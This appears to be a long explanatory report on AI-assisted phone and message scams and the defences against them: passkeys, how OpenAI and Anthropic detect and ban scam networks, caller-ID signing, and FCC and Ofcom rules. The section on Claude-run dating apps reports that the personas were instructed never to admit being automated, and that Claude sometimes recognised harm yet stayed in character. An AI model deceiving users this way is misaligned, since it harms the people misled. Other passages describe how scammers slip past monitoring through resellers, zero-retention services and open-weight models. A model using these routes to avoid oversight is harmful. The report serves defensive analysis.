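A customer who logs in with a passkey has no secret that she could repeat to someone else. When she registers the passkey, her device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a fresh random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A hardware key works much the same way but stores the private key in a small separate device, often one that plugs into a computer.

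The customer never sees a passkey's private key, so she cannot read it to a caller. A fake website can't get a usable signature from her either, because each passkey works only at the web address where she registered it.

| Item | Can she tell a caller? | How long it stays useful to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's maiden name | Yes | For life |
| Password | Yes | Until she changes it |
| One-time code | Yes | Minutes, for one login |
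| Passkey or hardware key | No | Nothing to steal by asking |

A passkey's protection holds however persuasive the caller is, which makes it more dependable than the warnings in the ViKing experiment. But it covers only the login, so a customer can still disclose her date of birth or agree to send money. If the website also accepts a password and a texted code, a caller can ask for those instead.

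### Account recovery by phone

People lose phones and hardware keys, and companies need some way to let them back in. If a company does this by asking a few personal questions over the phone, the account is only as secure as those questions. Barr describes how criminals use this against health accounts. They confirm through the phone menu that an account exists, then persuade an employee to change the phone number on it. The next password reset code goes to the criminal's phone, so nobody has to trick the customer into reading it out.

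NIST treats a change of phone number as the addition of a new login method, which requires more than a caller's word. It also advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recently replaced SIM card, before sending a code. Goodwin recommends that financial firms check requests to reset a login as strictly as requests to wire money.

Callers posing as a company's IT staff also use the move to passkeys as a pretext. According to Google Cloud, they tell employees that they must switch to passkeys, then send them to a fake site that captures their passwords and codes. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) reports that one extortion group has targeted passkey registration for Microsoft 365 users since April 2026. A criminal who registers their own passkey on a victim's account would have a login as resistant to phishing as the victim's.

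Companies can avoid some recovery calls by giving customers single-use recovery codes to keep at home. But a customer can read those to a caller as easily as a texted code, and NIST does not count them as resistant to phishing. A second passkey or hardware key, registered in advance and kept somewhere safe, lets the customer back in without a code that she could read to a caller.

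## How AI companies detect harvesting and scam campaigns

A criminal who runs an agent on a commercial language model sends all of the agent's conversations through an AI company's computers. CallFlow, for example, relied on OpenAI and ElevenLabs. An AI company can therefore compare thousands of conversations from one campaign, whereas each victim sees only their own. But the company can't see what happens outside its service, such as whether somebody used a stolen password.

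### Signs of a campaign

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated tools for screening what users write, including blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as fraudulent or harmless). These tools should easily catch an open request for a fake message from a bank.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or criminal depending on the context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. For example, forty accounts translating nearly identical love letters would be suspicious, even though one such request would mean little.

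Nobody could read enough conversations to find patterns of harvesting or scamming by hand. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used software that summarises a user's activity in stages and picks out users for human reviewers to examine. Anthropic built the software to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, but the method would also suit detecting a scam spread over hundreds of ordinary-looking chats.

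AI companies can identify a criminal from account details before any conversation starts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that uses fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. In October 2024, the group opened four accounts using internet addresses and domains that Google and a security company had already linked to it. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before the group typed anything, and the group abandoned the other two. It still went on to compromise more than 140 victims without the accounts.

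Payment data also helps companies detect these campaigns. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, draws on users' posts to report that in early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. Such a limit would make it more expensive to replace banned accounts.

Other leads come from outside, including users' reports, other technology companies and independent researchers.

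### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of what happens after an automated system flags an account or conversation, though it concerns violence rather than fraud. A trained reviewer examines what was flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find that the user broke the rules. If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

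OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Most scams probably do not meet that test, but the company has still shared information about scam networks with authorities.

Anthropic describes a similar process with two more steps. Investigators identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows, and the company then uses their findings to improve its classifiers and other safeguards. Both companies also share technical traces, such as web domains and internet addresses, that other companies can look for in their own records. This matters because a banned scammer still has a website, a list of targets and accounts on messaging apps.

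### Scam networks that used ChatGPT

The networks in OpenAI's October 2025 cases probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and create social media content. In one Cambodian operation, scammers pasted in what appeared to be targets' replies and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert.

Another operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen supposed investors discussing their investments, in a conversation the scammers had written themselves and translated from Chinese in one block. One of the texts reached an OpenAI investigator, who could then see the scheme as a target would.

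OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two further Cambodian operations. The first, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers pressed him for larger and larger payments, using ChatGPT alongside automated replies. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000 but was worth about $1,200.

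"False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms, offered to recover the losses and asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, but also to make fake bar association cards. One website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account.

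OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that combined romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, shared its findings with other companies and authorities, and tried to make it harder for the scammers to return.

Many of these scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, which gave investigators unusually clear evidence. A scam centre in Myanmar used it to assign desks and dormitory beds. Workers in the Date Bait network had it write daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each target, meaning the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A fully automated phone agent would leave far less evidence, because the AI company would see only its instructions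 and its conversations with victims.

### Profiling and conversation with Claude

Two of Anthropic's August 2025 cases are closer to data harvesting. In one, a criminal gave Claude logs that malware had copied from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited into categories and ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each site. The resulting behavioural profile could help a caller choose a target and a believable story. The criminal showed off the method on a Russian-language hacking forum.

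The other case was a Telegram bot that had more than 10,000 monthly users and wrote messages for romance scammers. It offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic found the bot through a lead from an independent researcher.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation. An app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. The studio made money by limiting how many messages people could send and charging for more.

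Claude ran these conversations by itself. The studio instructed each persona to follow a fixed series of stages, avoid requests for video calls and never admit to being automated. Paid workers handled live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Other software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam-compound insiders in 2024 and 2025, and none knew of an operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage. This studio came close to doing so. Anthropic does not report that the studio collected personal data for later use, but some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, so the studio still received sensitive information.

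| Case | Main work of the model | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Receptionist chatbot, messages, reports on targets | Not stated |
| False Witness | Translation, fake documents | Not stated |
| Poipet network | Personas, messages, forged images | Lead from WhatsApp |
| Profiles from stolen logs | Sorting victims' browsing data | Not stated |
| Romance scam bot | Messages for human scammers | Lead from a researcher |
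| Dating apps | Whole conversations | Not stated |

Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used. The studio got most of its access through resellers in China, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for abusive accounts often catch accounts obtained this way. Those checks may have caught some of the studio's accounts without anyone recognising that they were used for a dating scam.

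### Old schemes, fewer people

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that scammers were mostly adding AI to existing schemes, not inventing new ones. Its cases support this, since romance and investment scams long predate chatbots. Even the dating apps relied on an old trick, and Anthropic found no new technique for misusing a model in that case.

OpenAI could study only the criminals it caught, many of whom typed their requests into ChatGPT. A scammer who used an automated agent might connect it to a model through separate software or run a downloaded model, and would be less likely to appear in this sample.

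An old scheme can also do more damage when it needs fewer people. In OpenAI's 2025 cases, AI mainly helped human scammers write and translate, while the dating apps used it to replace most of the people holding conversations. Replacing people matters more for data harvesting than whether the story is new.

OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a major reason Date Bait, one of its February 2026 cases, attracted so many people. This suggests another limit on how much AI helps scammers, since better writing or a more persuasive chatbot is only useful if people contact them.

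### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. The estimate first appeared in OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, which attributes it to the investigator Jack Stubbs and reports about 15 million messages a month for "scam checks".

The ratio's units are unclear. The newsletter compares people protecting themselves with attempts at misuse, while OpenAI's recap of a public event compares interactions with attempts. One attempt could be a single message or a month-long campaign. The newsletter doesn't explain how Stubbs counted either side.

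The ratio probably overstates how often people use ChatGPT to check for scams compared with how often they use it to run them. Scammers have good reason to hide their purpose, so their use is harder to count than that of someone who pastes in a suspicious text and asks whether it is genuine.

If the ratio compares messages, 15 million scam checks would correspond to about 5 million scam messages a month. The dating apps produced messages on Claude at almost exactly that rate. A single undetected operation of the same size on ChatGPT would double the number of scam messages and halve the ratio from 3 to 1.5.

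Even an accurate ratio would not show whether ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes, because a scam check usually protects one person, while a scammer can send one AI-written text to thousands. The estimate is still evidence that many people seek a second opinion before they respond. OpenAI says it saw ChatGPT correctly identify scams from every operation in its October 2025 report, but it gives no overall error rate.

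### Why bans give no detection rate

A detection rate is the share of existing campaigns that a company catches. Companies know how many campaigns they catch but not how many exist, because nobody can count the ones they miss.

OpenAI's published cases do not show what share of networks it detects. By October 2025, it had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds. That would be a detection rate of about 80% if it had missed 10 others, but 10% if it had missed 360.

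Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or criminals opening more throwaway accounts. The totals also cover every kind of violation, and one scam network may account for thousands of bans.

Outside leads reveal a little about what companies miss. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network only after WhatsApp contacted it, and Anthropic learned through a researcher about a bot with more than 10,000 monthly users. Apparently, neither company's own systems had led it to these operations first.

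Companies could use such leads to estimate a detection rate. In a hypothetical case, if WhatsApp independently identified 50 scam networks that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 10 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 20%. The true rate might be lower, because careless networks are easier for both companies to find. An AI company could also have testers run simulated campaigns on its service without warning its investigators, then count how many the investigators caught.

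The harm is nearly as hard to measure. OpenAI describes Date Bait as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its main evidence is the scammers' own messages, which suggested they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this. Workers who report to a supervisor may exaggerate, and a target who replies has not necessarily paid. In an earlier case, OpenAI thought the scam probably had a low success rate because many targets were sceptical.

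### Campaigns spread over several companies

The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its paid workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures. The company behind the picture editor would have seen only requests to alter portraits. A phone agent can be split up similarly, with one company supplying the language model and another the voice.

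Sharing information helps investigators connect these pieces. OpenAI has joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which promotes intelligence sharing, and both AI companies exchange findings with competitors. But somebody usually has to notice one part of a campaign before anyone can look for the rest.

Resellers make detection harder. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the account's activity did not represent any one person. In another, a platform served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It used a service with zero data retention, so nobody kept the content of its requests. Its operator regained access within days of a ban and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Scammers could use all of these methods.

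Testers have bypassed AI companies' safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Models that nobody monitors

An AI company can close an account, but it can't switch off an open-weight model that a criminal has already downloaded, and the criminal can remove any monitoring software that came with it. Zhan and Such built all their malicious chatbots on open-weight models.

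A ban may achieve little once software is finished, as one of Anthropic's surveillance cases shows. A consultant used Claude to design and write a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped Claude from helping with further development, but the system runs on local models, so it kept working.

Someone building a phone agent could do the same, using a commercial model to write the software and a downloaded one to make the calls. The AI company could then detect the project only during development, when the builder's requests for help with phone connections and speech software might look like those of any legitimate call centre. Bans can still hinder criminals who lack the skill or suitable computers to run a model locally.

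### Fraud that resembles customer service

A fraudulent agent may ask a caller the same questions, in the same order, as a bank's legitimate agent may ask, such as their name, date of birth and a recent transaction. The dating apps posed a similar problem, because their instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude recognised harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

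As with phishing emails, the rarity of fraud makes false alarms a problem. Suppose one in a thousand customer-service conversations is fraudulent, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 fraudulent and 9,990 honest ones. A reviewer would have to examine about 12 flagged conversations to find one fraud.

Examining a whole account usually reduces false alarms, because an honest user is unlikely to trigger many by chance. It helps less with customer service agents. A real bank's agent asks every caller the same questions, so a classifier that misjudges one call may misjudge thousands.

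The most useful evidence is outside the conversation. An AI company would need to know whether its customer really represents the bank it names, and where people's answers are sent. It could require businesses to prove their identity before they deploy an agent that asks for personal data. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, where it wants to verify users and their institutions because harmful research can look just like useful research. The identity checks would have to be stricter than those of some voice-cloning companies, which accepted a ticked box as proof of consent.

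### The privacy cost of monitoring

OpenAI uses people's prompts to prevent fraud and other misuse, according to the technology site Gizmodo. A human reviewer may read flagged conversations. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and requires them to keep conversations confidential, but they may still read an honest user's discussion of an illness, a divorce or a client's finances.

Monitoring also exposes people who never chose to use the AI company's service, because when a scammer pastes in a victim's messages, the company receives them. A crude filter could also penalize people who paste in a message to ask whether it is a scam, since it contains the same fraudulent text that a classifier is meant to detect.

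Mistaken bans harm legitimate users. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The other bans were not necessarily correct, since many people never appeal and a company can reject a valid complaint.

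Automated summaries can reduce how much reviewers read, but software still has to process the original conversations. Keeping less data protects users if someone hacks the AI company, but makes it harder to reconstruct a campaign that took weeks. This conflict is greatest with zero data retention, which a hospital may have good reasons to insist on but which would benefit a fraudulent call centre just as much.

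Checking businesses that deploy agents to ask the public for personal data seems a better first step than reading more of everyone's conversations. Most of the burden would fall on companies that want to collect sensitive information, and the checks would provide evidence that isn't in the conversations. Closer reading is easier to justify once an account has other warning signs, such as stolen payment cards or a tip from WhatsApp. Monitoring every private chat more closely would burden all honest users, while the most capable criminals could move to models that nobody monitors.

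## Caller identity and customer checks on phone networks

A criminal who runs a language model on their own computer can avoid AI companies but still needs a phone company to call ordinary phone numbers. The originating phone company, whose customer places the call, can check who that customer is and which numbers they may use. The companies that carry and deliver the call can also refuse it.

Many scam callers rely on spoofing, making a call display a number that they have no right to use. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) that this is possible because every call carries one number that phone companies use to identify where it started and another that appears on the recipient's screen. The two can differ for honest reasons, such as when a call centre that works for several businesses displays each client's own number.

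Spoofing isn't essential, however. A caller can rent genuine numbers, or send a message that persuades the victim to call.

### How phone companies sign calls

Since 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large phone companies to sign calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN, named after two sets of technical standards.

When a dentist's office phones a patient, for example, the office's phone company creates a short digital record containing both phone numbers, the time and a rating of how much the company knows about the caller. The company signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.

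The patient's phone company uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record. The key comes with a certificate, which only approved authorities can issue. The company also checks that the numbers in the record match those on the call and that the record is recent, so nobody can reuse an old signature on a new call. If the call passes these checks, the patient's phone may show a tick or a phrase such as "caller verified".

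| Rating | What the signing company confirms | Typical call |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who may use the displayed number | A dentist calling from the office's own line |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | A call centre displaying a client's number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arriving from abroad |

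A low rating is weak evidence of fraud, because honest call centres and travellers get B and C ratings too. A phone company that blocked every call rated below A would cut off many legitimate callers, so the rating works better as one warning sign among several.

The system also depends on every network along the call's route using internet technology. Older networks set up calls with signals that have no place for the signed record, so the record is lost when a call crosses one, even if the first and last companies use newer equipment. The patient's phone company then receives an unsigned call and cannot tell whether anyone ever signed it. In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies with older equipment to adopt another way of authenticating calls.

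### Valid signatures on dishonest calls

A valid signature confirms where the information about a number came from, but it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a number in the name of a small company has a right to display it. If the phone company knows that customer, it can correctly give the calls an A rating, even if the caller claims to be from a bank.

Phone companies can also sign false information. The fake recording of President Biden went out by phone in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary. It suggested that voters skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network, gave them A ratings even though they displayed the number of a former state party official who had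 nothing to do with them.

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) attributes Lingo's incorrect ratings to a failure to use reasonable customer checks, which the reliability of the signature depended on. In a 2024 settlement, Lingo agreed to collect records of each business customer's registration and address, evidence that the business really operates, and the name of a person authorised to act for it.

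Signatures are still useful after a fraudulent call, because they identify the company that vouched for the number. They could also protect automated phone lines like the one described by Krebs on Security, which relied on the displayed number. A card company could read out transactions only on calls with an A rating and ask other callers to log in. That would make spoofing a customer's number less useful, although it would not stop someone calling from the customer's unlocked phone.

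### The law on AI voices

In February 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law bans most artificial or recorded voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented beforehand. The FCC was interpreting an existing law, so the ruling took effect immediately.

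An AI agent that phones strangers' mobiles without their consent therefore usually breaks US law, even if it is honest about who is calling. This makes enforcement easier, because nobody has to prove that the caller intended fraud, but the law is less likely to deter a criminal who is already committing fraud. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million without relying on the ruling, under a separate law against spoofing a number with intent to defraud or cause harm.

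The ruling now carries less weight in private lawsuits because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices, though a synthetic voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" well.

The consent rule mainly burdens lawful callers, since they are the ones who follow it. Leybzon and colleagues could use an AI interviewer because their survey panel had opted in, but a pollster calling randomly chosen mobiles could not.

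Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to waive the rule for political callers. It argues that AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rules restrict free speech. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the waiver would limit the number of calls and let people opt out. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the advocacy group Common Cause and FCC commissioner Anna Gomez oppose it. A commissioner has warned of a "tsunami of robocalls", according to Schenck's *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition* (2026).

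The FCC sought public comments on the petition and could have ruled before the midterm elections, but it had not done so by 20 October 2026, two weeks before the vote. It is unclear whether the agency has ruled since then.

A waiver could give data harvesters a better cover story. If people grew used to unsolicited AI calls about politics, a fake pollster could ask for their age, address and occupation without seeming unusual. The "lifestyle surveys" that National Trading Standards described in Britain already use a similar pretext. Fraud would remain illegal under a waiver, and Swenson notes that some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply.

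### Adopted rules and proposals in the United States

News coverage often describes the FCC's proposals and its adopted rules in similar terms, but phone companies have to follow only the adopted ones.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI voices count as artificial | Ruling in force since February 2024 |
| Phone companies must know their customers | In force, with no specific checks required |
| Phone companies must block numbers on a do-not-originate list | Adopted |
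| More internet phone companies must certify how they use numbers | Adopted in December 2025, in effect from March 2026 |
| Three Chinese companies lose direct access to US numbers | Approved on 19 November 2026 |
| Identity checks and fines for each illegal call | Proposed in April 2026 |
| Certification for every company that receives numbers | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Waiver for political AI calls | Requested, still pending on 20 October 2026 |

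The do-not-originate rule covers numbers that should never place calls, such as a bank's number that only receives them. According to PolicyRisk's *Phone Companies Must Now Block Those Pesky Illegal Robocalls*, all domestic phone companies must block calls that display a number on a reasonable do-not-originate list. This stops a caller from displaying the number on the back of a victim's bank card if that number is listed, but the caller can still display unlisted numbers.

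The certification rule adopted in December applies to internet phone companies that get numbers directly from the national numbering system. The FCC says all of them must now follow the same rules to keep that access. The obligations already applied to newer companies, and Roth Jackson's *FCC Adopts Certification Obligations for I-VoIP Providers* (2026) explains that the change extends them to companies that obtained numbers before 8 August 2024. The rules took effect on 19 March 2026, but the new certifications have a separate compliance date.

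On 19 November, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The decision also restricts companies that use equipment from Huawei and ZTE (KFBK News Radio, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*, 2026). The FCC presented it as a measure against robocalls and spying. It will probably have little effect on scam calls, because a scammer can spoof a US number without access to one, or rent one from another company.

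Companies often buy phone numbers in bulk and resell them to other companies, which may resell them again, so the company that first received a number may not know who uses it. In March, the FCC (2026) proposed requiring every company that receives numbers, directly or indirectly, to certify and disclose more about them. According to PolicyRisk's *FCC Cracks Down on Robocall Enablers with Number Tracking Rules* (2026), the agency also asked whether to allow only one level of resale, so that a reseller could serve its own customers but not supply other resellers. That would make a number's user easier to trace, but it would also end the business of lawful wholesalers further down the chain.

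### Checking the customer

Phone companies can correctly sign a fraudster's calls, so checking customers before they place any calls could prevent more harm than checking numbers. US rules already require originating phone companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. The rules do not specify those measures, and the FCC says some companies do too little.

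The April proposal would require a name, physical address, government identification number and alternative phone number from every new or renewing customer. Customers who place large volumes of calls would also have to state what the calls are for and the internet address they will come from. Phone companies might have to check this information against identity documents, company records and evidence of a real business. All three commissioners approved the proposal, according to the FCC (2026), but the vote only opened it to public comment.

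The FCC also lists warning signs that should prompt a closer look, including a virtual office, a newly created website or email address, and payment in cryptocurrency. Many honest start-ups would show one or two of these, so the signs are better reasons to ask more questions than to refuse service.

Checks of this kind work partly by making each new account more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a criminal spends $500 on a false company and its paperwork, and every 10,000 calls produce 100 records of personal data. If the phone company closes the account after 10,000 calls, the $500 adds $5 to the cost of each record. Closing it after 1,000 calls would raise that to $50. Both amounts would be well above the $0.50 to $1.16 per secret that ViKing's calls cost.

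Quick detection matters as much as the original identity check. The FCC expects phone companies to watch for inconsistencies, such as a supposedly American business calling from a foreign internet address or a dormant account that suddenly places many calls. It asks whether these signs should trigger a new identity check.

Criminals may pass the first check with stolen documents. For example, the photographs of faces and identity documents that Balonx collected could help someone open a phone account in a victim's name. The data one phone agent collects could then help its operator get phone numbers for the next campaign. A phone company would do little to prevent this if it only stored a copy of the document without confirming that it belongs to the applicant.

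The checks would also create new stores of sensitive data. The FCC is considering making phone companies keep customers' information and supporting records for four years after they leave, and asks how to protect this data. A thief who broke into a phone company's systems could steal more identity documents than an AI phone agent could collect in months. Requiring documents only from customers who want to make large volumes of calls would reduce that risk and still cover most mass calling campaigns, though criminals could try to spread their calls over many small accounts.

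### Fines and objections from phone companies

The FCC proposes a base fine of $2,500 per illegal call for phone companies that break the customer-check rule. A campaign of 10,000 illegal calls could therefore cost a company $25 million. Under the alternative of a fine per customer, the base amount would be the same whether the customer made ten illegal calls or ten million.

A fine that large gives phone companies a strong reason to refuse customers they doubt, including some honest ones. A single customer who deceives a small company could bankrupt it. The FCC cites letters from industry groups in its questions about smaller companies, flexibility, and whether a company that follows approved practices should be safe from penalties. Such protection seems reasonable for a company that made real checks, if it also acts when a customer's calls become suspicious.

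The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, wanted phone companies to be allowed to rely on checks that another company had already made. The FCC declined for now because this could create a loophole, letting one careless company approve a criminal for many others. The American Bankers Association supports stricter checks, and the proposal uses banks' own identity rules as a model.

The FCC is also considering measures against companies that keep accepting bad traffic. Phone companies already file descriptions in the Robocall Mitigation Database of how they prevent illegal calls, and they must refuse calls that come directly from unlisted companies. In its April proposal, the FCC asks whether each company should also have to certify its customer checks there or pay for an independent audit. An audit would be more informative, since a dishonest company can easily make a false certification.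 State attorneys general have also suggested ways to strengthen the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

Another question is whether every later company on a call's route should have to block traffic from an originating company that fails to check its customers. Such a rule could cut off a careless company entirely, even if it routed its calls through intermediaries. But a company several steps along the route may not know where a call started. A STIR/SHAKEN signature can identify the company that signed the call, unless the signature was lost when the call crossed an older network.

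### Phone farms

A phone farm is one operator's collection of phones, or of devices that each hold many SIM cards. Its calls come from genuine mobile numbers, so a mobile company can give them A ratings without being wrong about the numbers.

In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had dismantled a network in the New York area with more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards. At a hypothetical 50 calls per card per day, that many cards could place five million calls daily. Few criminal groups could hire enough people to talk to everyone who answered, so AI agents could make such networks much more useful for voice phishing.

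SIM farm operators can also spread calls over many cards so that no single number looks unusually busy. Mobile companies are more likely to notice when somebody buys or activates hundreds of cards together. The FCC asks what companies do about such bulk purchases and about prepaid cards sold in shops, but it also wants to avoid making cheap phone service harder to get. Limiting how many cards one person can activate would inconvenience few ordinary customers. Farm operators could get around the limit by paying other people to buy cards, though that would take time and leave more witnesses.

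### Britain's rules for calls from abroad

Britain bars phone companies from connecting calls with invalid caller information but does not require them to sign calls. Ofcom's guidance on complying with this binding rule covers how to treat calls that arrive from abroad but display a British number.

| Number displayed on a call from abroad | What the phone company should do | Start date |
|---|---|---|
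| British landline | Block the call, with limited exceptions | January 2025 |
| British mobile, verified on arrival | Show the number | Already normal practice |
| British mobile, not verified | Connect the call but withhold the number | 15 July 2027 |

When a call from abroad shows a British number, landline numbers are easier to deal with than mobile numbers because landlines do not travel. A call showing a British mobile number may come from a British customer on holiday. If the customer is using a 4G or 5G network abroad, the call usually passes through their own mobile company, which verifies the number. Calls on older 2G and 3G networks may reach Britain by other routes, where nobody can check the number. Ofcom decided against blocking these unverified calls because that would also block calls from genuine travellers.

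BT Group reported the best available result from the landline measure, saying that its blocking stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month. It received very few complaints about calls blocked by mistake. BT started blocking before Ofcom issued its current guidance, so the result shows what the method can do rather than the effect of the rule. The figure counts blocked calls and doesn't measure how much fraud was prevented. Some phone companies told Ofcom that scammers may have switched to spoofing mobile numbers after landline numbers became harder to use.

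When a call from abroad displays a British mobile number, Britain's mobile companies can match it to one of their own travelling customers only about one time in six. Some of the unmatched calls are lawful, because businesses can use virtual mobile numbers through internet services based abroad. But Ofcom thinks criminals probably spoof British mobile numbers in tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year.

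### How much withholding a number could help

In a February 2026 survey for Ofcom, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number. If people behave as they say, a campaign that had to switch from spoofed mobile numbers to withheld ones would reach 29% fewer people. Its operator would have to place about 41% more calls to reach the same number. That would be fairly cheap for an AI agent, because unanswered calls use no speech services.

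The measure could do more against scams that imitate a particular person. Phones display a contact's name when a call comes from a saved number, so a caller who spoofs the mobile number of someone's sister can make her name appear on the screen while an AI agent speaks in her cloned voice. Once phone companies withhold unverified numbers, a caller abroad would no longer be able to make her name appear.

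Ofcom expects people to receive significantly fewer scam calls that appear to come from British mobiles. It estimates that phone scams cost about £200 million a year and says its original proposals could reduce losses by millions or tens of millions of pounds. Both figures are rough. Ofcom based the £200 million estimate on bank data and a crime survey, and BT objected that there is no definitive evidence of how much harm spoofed mobile numbers cause. Ofcom accepts that it cannot measure this harm directly, but withholding numbers costs little enough that even a modest reduction in fraud would probably justify it.

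Some honest callers will lose out. A traveller's number may show as withheld when they call from an old network, and some people pay for services that automatically reject such calls. Ofcom originally wanted mobile companies to route these calls through the traveller's own network and restore the number. It dropped that requirement after learning that each company would have to renegotiate arrangements with many of its several hundred foreign partners, and that this type of call is becoming rarer.

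Businesses that use virtual mobile numbers face a longer-lasting problem because their calls from abroad might always appear as withheld. The phone company Magrathea warned that treating indirect routes as fraudulent would harm competition and innovation. Ofcom replied that these businesses can use landline numbers or authorised routes that preserve the displayed number. That can work for a large company, but a self-employed plumber with a virtual mobile number may not know which route their calls take.

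Other critics doubted the benefit to the public. The Communications Council UK, a trade body, warned that people might trust visible mobile numbers too much. The consumer group Which? asked Ofcom to look more closely at blocking, because people willing to answer withheld numbers may gain little. Ofcom replied that these people would at least be less likely to trust the caller. It also didn't want people to ignore every withheld number, since health services use them to protect patients' privacy.

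The guidance does not apply to calls through apps such as WhatsApp. Ofcom also warns that scammers can still use genuine British SIM cards, so the guidance cannot stop a phone farm inside Britain.

### When the victim places the call

These measures differ most in how they affect genuine numbers and callback phishing.

| Measure | Calls with spoofed numbers | Rented numbers and phone farms | Callback phishing |
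|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | Helps if companies sign accurately and the signature survives | Little effect | No effect |
| US consent rule for AI voices | Makes most calls to mobiles illegal but doesn't block them | Same | Does not cover the victim's call |
| Proposed US customer checks | Could exclude some callers | Probably the most effective | Could help if the supplier also originates calls |
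| Proposed US rules on numbers | Little effect | Could make users easier to trace | Could make users easier to trace |
| Ofcom's mobile guidance | Removes the false number on unverified calls from abroad | No effect on calls within Britain | No effect |

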